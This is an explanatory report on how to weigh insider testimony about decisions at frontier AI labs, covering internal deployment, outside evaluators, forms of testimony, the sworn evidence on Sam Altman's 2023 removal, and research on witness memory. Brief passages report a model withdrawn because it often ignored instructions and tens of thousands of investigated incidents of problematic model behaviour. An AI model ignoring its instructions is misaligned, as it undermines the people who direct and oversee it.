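# Evaluating insider testimony as evidence about decisions at AI labs

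## What is insider testimony about an AI lab, and why is it used as evidence?

Insider testimony about an AI lab is a statement about the company's internal events by someone who works or worked there, sat on its board or dealt with it closely. This report covers the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Reporters base articles on insiders' statements, legislators cite them when drafting bills, and lawyers collect them under oath. They rely on them largely because labs make most of their decisions in meetings and chat channels that outsiders never see.

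These accounts can also be wrong. Insiders forget, take sides, repeat what a colleague told them, and speak to reporters on terms that readers cannot see. Anyone who writes the history of these companies or tries to regulate them has to decide how far to believe insiders.

### Decisions that leave no public trace

A lab deploys a model internally when it uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, without offering it to customers. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a public release generates user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors regardless of what the company chooses to disclose, while internal use generates none of these. Kwon and Casper compare this with US nuclear inspectors, who work on site with live monitoring data. A model can stay hidden for a long time. OpenAI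 staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information that labs should reveal about such models and that outsiders mostly lack. This includes the tasks the models perform, how long they run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, which uses the lab forbids and who has access. Labs do volunteer some of this information. For example, Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model before releasing it. But in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and colleagues found no public evidence for or against the possibility that labs use internal systems with minimal scrutiny.

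Similarly, a published safety test result does not show how much time the testers had. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut that time from months to days. Chivers (2025) summarised the story the same day in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* puts the time at six months for GPT-4 and days, sometimes less than a week, for newer models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had noted in February 2025 that it received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before that model's release. This is a dated record from a named outside organisation, but it covers only one model and one outside evaluator, and it does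 not show how long OpenAI's own staff had.

Board disputes and the reasons behind release decisions are harder still to see from outside. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, the public learned of the decision at once but learned the reasons mostly from participants. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) mentions that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, in 2026 because it judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. Anyone could see that the model was not released. The explanation may well be complete, but only people who took part in the discussion can know whether cost or timing also mattered.

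Sometimes only insiders know even how many things have gone wrong. In September 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour, far more than the public knew of. The sources also said that most had caused no known real-world harm and that some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and said the company was pausing training on its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

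### Why official disclosure does not fill the gap

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. METR spent 11 weeks on one such assessment between August and October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR therefore still relied partly on insider testimony, despite having far better access than any journalist.

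METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

OpenAI began a comparable programme in November 2026, with staff from four outside organisations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One participant, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI responded that there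 are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, and that assessors may ask to speak to more staff.

Regulators see only a little more than the public. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that also protects some whistleblowers, developers send the state confidential summaries of risk. Kwon and Casper observe that the law does not require developers to share the underlying test data and provides no way to verify the summaries independently.

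### What insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, a researcher who signs as Buck estimates how much a person learns by working at an AI lab. He measures this by how many months ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be worth as much as an employee's access. His median guess is 2.5 months, close to the median view of the lab staff he asked. He is unusually well connected, and he says the figure would differ for other people.

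Buck puts most weight on knowledge of how labs train current models to behave safely, what problems come up and how staff deal with them. He also values knowing how the organisation works, who in it is trustworthy, and how people react to evidence that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. He ranks early knowledge of what models can do second, and technical secrets last. Insiders have sometimes had that early knowledge many months before the public. By his account, OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before release, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months.

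His measure of information's value suits a forecaster better than a historian, because it is based partly on how soon the information will become public anyway. Outsiders may never learn who argued against a release, or why, unless a participant tells someone.

Insiders' knowledge is also limited. Employees know their own company but learn about other labs when everyone else does, and labs keep some projects secret from most of their own staff. Buck estimates that a technical employee knows enough to close more than half of the gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive, which still leaves a lot the employee doesn't know. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures there were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was doing the work. The value of insider testimony therefore depends much more on how close the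 person was to the particular decision than on their job title.

### The forms testimony takes

Insiders speak in several settings, and each one affects what they are likely to tell and who can challenge it.

| Form | Speaker's name | Under oath? | Usual timing | Who asks the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation letter or post | Public, if the letter is | No | On leaving | Nobody |
| Open letter | Mostly public | No | During a live dispute | Nobody |
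| Press interview | Public or withheld | No | Same day to years later | A reporter |
| Memoir | Public | No | Years later | An editor, perhaps a publisher's lawyer |
| Report to a regulator | Known to officials, or withheld | Sometimes | Varies | Officials, if they follow it up |
| Deposition | On the legal record | Yes | Often years later | Lawyers for both sides |

One person may give testimony in more than one form. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that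 Coxon then told Axios in an interview that he had left two months before his stock options would have vested. Coxon chose every word of his resignation posts, but an interviewer can ask about what a speaker has left out.

Open letters represent more people than individual testimony does, but in less detail. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 lab employees backed the 2026 "pacing the frontier" petition. This is good evidence of how many people were willing to endorse a position, but weak evidence of what any one of them had seen.

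A regulator that receives an insider's report may have the power to demand documents. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, took his concerns about the company's AI image generator to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns, describes his case. Microsoft kept the product on the market and later updated some of its safety features.

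A memoir can give more context than a news article, but its author decides what to include, usually long after the event. In a deposition, a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before trial. The witness has much less control over what is covered than a memoirist does, because the opposing side's lawyers can press on points the witness would rather skip.

### Distinctions that affect an account's weight

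A first-hand account reports what the speaker saw, heard or did, while a second-hand account reports what someone else told the speaker. Press wording often obscures this difference, since "people familiar with the matter" can refer to either kind of source. In its summaries of anonymous cases, AIWI describes the sources for one story about OpenAI's data-centre project as three people directly involved, which gives readers some idea of their access. It describes the sources for another OpenAI story only as insiders at the company, so readers cannot tell what access they had.

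Insider testimony also differs in when it was produced. A retrospective account comes well after the event and draws mainly on memory. A contemporaneous record is a message, note, diary entry, log or recording from the time itself. It shows what somebody wrote on a given day, though the writer may have been mistaken or may have had an audience in mind. Many articles use both kinds. WIRED's December 2025 story on OpenAI's economic research, for example, drew on four people familiar with the matter and an internal Slack memo.

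Sources differ in who knows their identity. A named source is identified to readers, while a confidential source is known to the reporter or investigator but not to readers. "Anonymous" covers any source whose name readers don't know, and a source is fully anonymous when even the recipient of the information cannot tell who sent it. A reporter can check a confidential source's job history and ask follow-up questions, but may have nothing to examine in a fully anonymous tip except its contents.

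A witness who lies under oath can be charged with perjury, while someone who lies in an unsworn statement generally cannot. An oath therefore gives a witness a reason to be honest, but it doesn't correct a poor memory, and a witness can truthfully swear to having heard a false rumour. These distinctions are independent of one another, so a sworn statement may be second-hand and made five years after the event, while a fully anonymous tip may include a server log from the day in question.

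### How common anonymous accounts have become

AIWI keeps the most convenient public register of cases. In *Anonymous Sources*, AIWI reports that it tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of which concerned AI safety. It compares these with six cases involving named whistleblowers. AIWI's *ai and tech whistleblowers stories* gives dates between 2018 and 2024 for all six, so the register has no named cases from 2025 or early 2026.

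AIWI compiled the register by searching for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies. It found more than 70 and has published the first 22. Its staff worked from public material such as news articles, company documents and congressional records. They invited the whistleblowers to review the case studies but did not contact the companies, so the register contains published allegations that AIWI did not test.

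The ratio of 16 to six should be treated with care for other reasons too. A "case" is roughly a news story, and it may rest on one source or more than 30. Not all of these sources worked at a lab. One entry relies on a former Pentagon contracting official, another on federal employees, and a third partly on named nonprofit leaders. AIWI's summary also attributes six of the anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, while its list contains seven and six. The register was last updated in March 2026, before Coxon's resignation and the public dissent of that autumn, when several lab employees criticised their employers under their own names. The register is sound evidence that a large part of what the public hears from inside the labs now comes from people it cannot identify, but it does not establish the true proportion.

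### Four kinds of claim

An insider's account usually mixes claims of different kinds, and they need different evidence. Suppose a former employee of an imaginary lab tells a reporter four things:

- **Event:** "The lab cut testing of its new model from eight weeks to nine days."
- **Words:** "At the Monday meeting the chief executive said, 'We launch on Friday whatever the results.'"
- **Motive:** "She did it to beat a rival's launch."
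- **Pattern:** "Management always overrode the safety team."

The cut in testing would leave traces in calendars and access logs, and a dozen people would have had to change their plans. The sentence at the meeting may survive in a recording or in someone's notes. If it doesn't, the evidence is the memory of those in the room, who can still be right or wrong about what was said. Either kind of claim can be hard to check. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A disagreement like that can be as much about what "disbanded" means as about which staff moved where.

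Nobody can observe a motive directly, so the employee has to infer it from what the chief executive said and did. The same conduct usually fits several motives. For example, she may have feared the rival, trusted the early results and wanted to please investors at the same time. Documents are of limited help because they record the reasons people gave, sometimes with a particular reader in mind. The chief executive's own later explanation is also evidence, but she has an interest in how her decision is judged.

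A claim about a pattern, such as "the safety team is always overruled," depends on how often the team objected and how often it prevailed, which the speaker has rarely counted. An employee on one team sees only some of the occasions and remembers the galling ones best, so "always" can be wrong even if every incident they describe is true. The September 2026 report on security incidents shows how much the total number of cases matters. Mills learned from sources that labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more on their models, so a small percentage of bad runs is enough to produce tens of thousands of incidents.

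Coxon's central charge is that Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating their competitors than about safety. This is a claim about both the labs' motives and their pattern of behavior. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". No single memo could settle that disagreement. An investigator would have to test the charge against specific, dated decisions, including those where each lab chose to wait as well as those where it pressed ahead.

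## What happened to the accounts of Sam Altman's removal once documents and sworn testimony appeared?

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within five days. Few decisions at an AI lab have left so much evidence: anonymous press reports, a law firm's review, books and articles, an internal memo, and finally sworn testimony from most of the people involved. The later evidence supported the main point of the early accounts, that senior colleagues had told the board they did not trust Altman, and some of those colleagues repeated it under oath. But many of the details came from fewer people than the public thought, and Altman has sworn that he is honest.

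### Five days in November

OpenAI had six directors at the time. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent directors. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman and took Brockman off the board. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, reported the same day that the board had called Altman "not consistently candid" and had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

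Brockman resigned within hours. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors stepped down. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal. Altman had his job back by 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

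### The first explanations

The board said in its statement that it removed Altman because his lack of candour had hindered the directors in doing their job. It gave no other reason and no example. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that there had been a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial or safety practices. Although Lightcap was writing at the time of the events, he was not a director and could only pass on what he had learned from the directors.

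Reporters filled the gap with the help of people they did not name. Four of their claims matter here because later evidence bears on them:

- Reuters reported in November 2023 that the board had approached Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies.
- The New York Times reported the same week that Toner had told executives that the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission.
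- The Washington Post reported that Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had forced Altman out as its president in 2019.
- The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Murati had complained about Altman before the removal. Fortune (2024) later summarised the paper's finding as being that the board had "in part seized upon" her criticism.

Murati answered the last of these in a note to staff. She wrote that she had never gone to the board about Altman, but that when individual directors asked for her views she gave them, and that Altman had already heard them all from her. (Reuters also reported a staff letter about a research project called Q*, whose part in the decision remains in dispute.)

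The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the removal for OpenAI's new board. OpenAI announced the result in March 2024 and said the firm had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed the removal to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI published only this summary, which is good evidence that trust had broken down but does not establish whether the directors were right to distrust him.

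In May 2024, on a TED podcast, Toner became the first director to give a detailed account under her own name. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said two executives had complained to the directors about him in October 2023 and supported their complaints with screenshots. Taylor replied for OpenAI that the review had found that concerns about product safety or finances were not behind the decision to remove Altman. Altman said he disagreed very significantly with her recollection.

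In March 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey published a reconstruction of the removal in the Wall Street Journal, ahead of a biography of Altman. She told the story partly by describing what the participants, including Sutskever, were thinking. A lawyer showed Sutskever the article when he gave a deposition that autumn.

### The memo behind the decision

Sutskever gave the deposition on 1 October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who helped to found and fund OpenAI and accused its leaders of betraying their nonprofit mission. Lawyers for Musk and for OpenAI both questioned him, largely about a document they called Exhibit 19. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, this was a 52-page memo he had sent to the three independent directors before the removal. On its first page he wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email because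 he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions go away.

Sutskever was less certain about who had asked him for supporting material. He first said it was "most likely" D'Angelo, then that it was either D'Angelo or all three directors together. He could not recall the date or the exact words, only that D'Angelo had asked something like whether he had screenshots. He was clear that the request came after he had told the directors his view of Altman.

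They had asked only for evidence against Altman. By then Sutskever also thought the right action was "termination", and he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The memo could still be accurate, but it was written to make the case against Altman, so it is unlikely to include the occasions when he had been straightforward.

Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati, as did several of the claims. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the claims one at a time and asked Sutskever what he had done to check each.

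| Subject of the claim | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have told him |
|---|---|---|
| Why Altman left Y Combinator | Murati, relaying Lightcap | Lightcap |
| How Brockman left Stripe, an earlier employer | Murati | Brockman |
| Whether Altman misreported the view of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, on a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with her screenshots | Kwon |
| Whether Altman retaliated after Murati criticised him | Screenshots from Murati, including her written review of him | Diane Yoon, who sat in on meetings between the two |

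He had not spoken to any of the people in the last column about these matters. When asked why, he said that it "didn't occur to me" and that he had fully believed what Murati told him.

Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, the internal body that reviewed models before release, or whether Altman had been for or against sending it there. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though at the time he thought he did. Eddy asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters, and he now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

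Some of the memo came from Sutskever's own experience. He accused Altman of telling him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever could vouch for what Altman had told him, but unless he was present when Altman spoke to Pachocki, he would have needed Pachocki to confirm the rest. Even if Altman did make incompatible promises, he may have been indecisive rather than deceitful. When Eddy pressed Sutskever on whether this amounted to lying, Sutskever's lawyer objected.

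The directors share responsibility for what went unchecked. Sutskever's memo named people they might want to talk to, including the executives Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. This was a reasonable start to an inquiry, but Sutskever did not know whether the directors had followed up and did not remember any discussion of it. He called the process that followed "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

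Sutskever had financial reasons to favor OpenAI when he testified. He still had a stake in the company, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He nevertheless confirmed that the memo reflected his view of Altman when he wrote it. Because that admission went against his interests, it is some evidence of what he believed in 2023, but it doesn't corroborate the claims he had taken from Murati.

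### How the Y Combinator claim reached the board

One passage of the memo shows how a claim can lose its origin as it travels. Sutskever wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", by which he meant creating chaos, starting too many projects and setting people against each other. The claim had passed through four sets of hands:

1. Lightcap told Murati something about Altman's departure. He had worked for Y Combinator's investment fund before joining OpenAI, so he may have known some of it directly, but Sutskever could not say what his basis was.
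2. Murati repeated the conversation to Sutskever.
3. Sutskever put it in the memo without asking Lightcap.
4. The memo went to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley.

To Sutskever's credit, the memo mentioned the conversation between Murati and Lightcap, so an attentive director could have seen that the claim was second-hand at best. But this claim, the least checked in the memo, helped support the others. If Altman had lost an earlier job for the same conduct, the complaints at OpenAI looked like part of a long pattern rather than a quarrel among executives.

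Graham gave a different account on X in May 2024, writing that Y Combinator had not fired Altman. He said that when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with Altman as its chief executive, the founders told Altman they should find somebody else to run Y Combinator if he meant to work at OpenAI full-time, and Altman agreed. Graham took part in these events and publicly put his name to his account, which neither the Washington Post's sources nor Lightcap had done, but he is also an old ally of Altman's.

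In both versions, the people behind Y Combinator told Altman that he could not carry on as he was. The versions differ over the reason, which was the only part relevant to the memo. On this evidence, the board had no good reason to treat Altman's departure from Y Combinator as a precedent.

### What the New Yorker added

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in the New Yorker that drew on memos the public had not seen. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they had material compiled by Sutskever and by Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The reporters described this material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

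The earlier accounts put the length of Sutskever's material at about 70 pages, but the lawyers counted 52. The most likely explanation is a second memo. Sutskever testified that he had also written a similar document critical of Brockman and sent it to the board. Musk's lawyers did not have it, and the deposition ended in an argument over whether they had ever asked for it. A memo of about 18 pages would reconcile the two figures, but Sutskever did not give its length, and attachments could also explain the gap. Anyone who cites either number should say which documents it covers.

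Amodei's private notes are valuable as corroboration of Sutskever's complaints about Altman. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so notes he made there cannot derive from the screenshots that Murati gave Sutskever in 2023. The two men had also been on opposite sides of a dispute described in Sutskever's memo. By Sutskever's account, Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Altman neither accepted nor rejected these terms, for which Sutskever faulted him. Sutskever told Eddy that he did not know the precise terms, but thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright. Because he and Amodei disagreed about what Altman should have done, their complaints about how Altman dealt with people corroborate each other better than complaints from two allies with the same grievance would.

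Amodei's account has limits as evidence because he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors and was a party to the quarrels he wrote about. Farrow described one of these quarrels in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Altman called Amodei and his sister Daniela, who was also at OpenAI then, into a room and accused them of working against him. Another executive, whom Altman had named as the source of the accusation, then joined them, so everyone in the room had a stake in how the meeting was later described.

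Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people connected with Altman. They found no single act that explained the removal, only many smaller episodes that critics took together as a reason not to trust him. Farrow said most of their sources had come to feel they could not rely on what Altman told them. Some episodes were trivial. Colleagues recalled that he claimed to be a champion table-tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he was probably joking. Anyone counting Altman's lies would have to make many similar judgements about whether a false claim was a lie or a joke.

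The number of sources is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many people can repeat the same unsupported claim. While reporting the story, Farrow kept hearing lurid allegations about Altman's private life, often from well-placed people who treated them as common knowledge. Government officials, investors and rivals called him about them. He spent months investigating, found no evidence, and concluded that competitors were spreading the allegations. He named intermediaries of Musk among those responsible. Musk declined an interview, though Farrow said that Musk's intermediaries responded on some points.

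So a story could spread to almost everyone in this circle without any basis. The complaints about Altman's candour are better supported, because messages and notes from the time back some of them and named people have sworn to them. The number of insiders who believe the complaints adds much less support.

By Farrow's account, Altman acknowledged having had some problems of this kind, connected them with a wish to please people, and said he had changed. This is closer to an admission that he told people what they wanted to hear than to the confession OpenAI's critics may take it for. It leaves open how often he knew that what he said was untrue.

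### The witnesses at trial

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and jurors watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked if she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied "not always", and she agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another.

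This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo episode from Sutskever's memo. Until then, the public record had contained Sutskever's version, which he got from Murati. Murati's sworn account is better evidence because she took part in the conversation, but she and Sutskever still count as one source on this point. Kwon could provide an independent check, since the dispute is about what he advised.

Murati also had a competing interest, because she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a rival AI company. But her testimony reflected badly on Musk as well. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she remembered him, too, as "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives.

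Toner, like Murati, appeared on video. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she told the jury there had been "no one single cause" and that the directors had acted on a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight. McCauley also testified about the decision. Toner's account agrees with what she had said two years earlier and with what Farrow and Marantz found, and it is evidence against the many 2023 theories that a single hidden event explained the removal.

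Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. He confirmed that he had written the memo, and said he signed the letter for Altman's return, days after the removal, to keep the company from being destroyed. His testimony suggests that he came to regret the consequences of the removal but still held to his reasons for it. In 2023, his reversal had been easy to read as a sign that he no longer believed his own complaints.

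The witnesses also differ in emphasis about who started the process. Toner said it began when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns. Sutskever stressed that the directors had asked him to prepare the memo. Murati had told staff in 2024 that directors came to her. All three statements can be true, since Sutskever could have raised his concerns first and received the request afterwards. But each witness attributes the first step to someone else, as people often do when describing a decision that went badly.

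Altman took the stand on 12 May. Musk's lawyers confronted him with the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner and with older criticism from his business career, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He said he disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His testimony is also sworn evidence, and he knows best what he intended, but he had more to lose than any other witness.

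The jury saw some messages from the week of the removal. In one exchange, Altman asked Murati, by then interim chief executive, whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange shows that the two were in touch during the crisis and that she did not soften the news, but it is not evidence of why the directors acted.

### How the anonymous reports fared

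The report about Murati's complaints was right, and if anything it understated her part, since she supplied most of the material in the memo. Her denial that she went to the board herself may also be accurate. Sutskever's testimony is consistent with it, because he was the one who sent the screenshots on. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo but did not definitely remember doing so. The two executives Toner described as having screenshots were very probably Sutskever and Murati. A listener in 2024 would have taken them for independent witnesses, although much of Sutskever's material had come from Murati.

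Sutskever also supported the report of Toner's remark. He recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied to the effect that this would be consistent with the mission. He was sure of the gist and thought she had put it even more directly, but he did not quote her. The remark is less startling in context, because the directors answered to a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity and had no duty to keep the company alive at any cost.

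Sutskever confirmed one of Hagey's claims about his state of mind and corrected another. She wrote that he had been waiting until the board's membership would allow Altman to be replaced. He confirmed this and said the moment came when a majority of directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. She also wrote that he had expected employees to cheer, but he said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Sutskever said he had never spoken to Hagey for the article, so she must have gotten both details from someone else or from documents. He could have mentioned his long wait to colleagues, but how he expected employees to feel was easier to get wrong.

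The accounts of the merger talks with Anthropic are the hardest to reconcile. Sutskever confirmed that the talks took place over the weekend after the removal. Toner told the other directors about the idea on a call, and a second call followed with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Reuters' unnamed sources had said that OpenAI's board approached Anthropic. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first, although he went on to describe the proposal as Anthropic's.

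Sutskever was unhappy about the idea of a merger and recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive". Eddy asked if anyone had advocated it, and he could not remember definitively. She then asked who had seemed most supportive, and he named Toner. Shortly before, Eddy had drawn out Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder whose former head is married to Daniela Amodei. OpenAI's side plainly wanted the board to look close to a competitor. Sutskever's answer may still be right, but it was one man's impression of his colleagues' attitudes, given nearly two years later in reply to a question that invited him to pick a name. Toner's trial testimony, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported it, concerned the reasons for the removal and did not touch on the merger. It would be fair to write that the talks happened and that Sutskever remembers Toner as the most supportive director,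 but not to state as fact that she was.

In these cases, the reporters' sources were most reliable about whether something had happened and less reliable about what a person had expected. Who first approached whom is still unclear, even after sworn testimony.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline on the verdict form.

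Both sides claimed more than that. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", an accusation they had disputed in court, and that the only question was when. The jury decided neither point. It did not need to consider whether Murati, Sutskever and Toner's accounts of Altman were right, or whether his own was, so the verdict is not a finding on the honesty of any of them.

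The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes Musk's statement that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Coverage from those days reports no filing. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if he won, a new trial would be about whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise to a charity. The reasons for Altman's removal would come up again only as evidence about Altman's character.

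## How well do people remember decisions they took part in?

The witnesses at Musk's trial described meetings from two and a half years earlier. Psychologists have studied memory over similar periods by comparing what people recall with tapes, written reports and questionnaires from the time. Participants tend to remember the situation they were in fairly well, but they forget most of what anyone said at a particular meeting. They are also poor at telling which of their memories are wrong.

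### Gist and exact words

People recall a meeting by rebuilding it from the fragments they remember and filling the gaps with what they know about how such meetings go, what they learned afterwards, and what they now think of those involved. The result feels like any other memory, so an honest witness can describe in detail something that never happened.

Psychologists distinguish memory for exact words (verbatim memory) from memory for their meaning (gist memory). Suppose the chief executive of the imaginary lab said, "We launch on Friday whatever the results." An employee who reports years later that the chief executive refused to move the date has remembered the gist. A colleague reports instead that she said she didn't care about safety. Reporters would be more likely to quote the colleague, who has remembered neither the words nor the gist. The colleague may have drawn that conclusion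 during the meeting and later remembered it as her statement.

### John Dean and the White House tapes

The best-known comparison of an insider's memory with a recording comes from the Watergate scandal. In June 1973 John Dean, formerly President Richard Nixon's counsel, told a Senate committee that Nixon knew of the effort to hide the White House's part in a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. Dean's 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings. He had no diary, so he used newspaper clippings to work out what he had been doing at each point. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then discovered that Nixon had been secretly taping conversations in the Oval Office.

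Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, checked Dean's testimony against the transcripts of two meetings, the only ones whose public transcripts appeared to be unedited. The first took place on 15 September 1972, nine months before Dean testified. A grand jury had just indicted the five Watergate burglars and two minor figures, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, but nobody more senior. Dean's job was to contain the investigation, and he went to see Nixon expecting praise.

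Dean told the senators that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that his chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, had kept him informed of Dean's work, told Dean he had done a good job, and was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean said he replied that he could not take the credit and warned that the matter might one day unravel. According to the transcript, Nixon said none of this at the start of the meeting, where Dean placed it, and Dean gave no such warning but predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did compliment him later in the conversation for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot that phrase. Neisser concluded that Dean's account of the opening had almost none of the gist, let alone the words, and that Dean was describing the meeting as he felt it should have gone.

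Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean on the exact language. Dean first admitted that he could not recall whether Nixon had said that nobody in the White House had been indicted. As Baker kept asking, Dean began to vouch for particular phrases and insisted that he had used the word "contained" to Nixon, though it appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thought the questioning may have made Dean more believable, because he seemed to remember the gist well and the occasional exact word.

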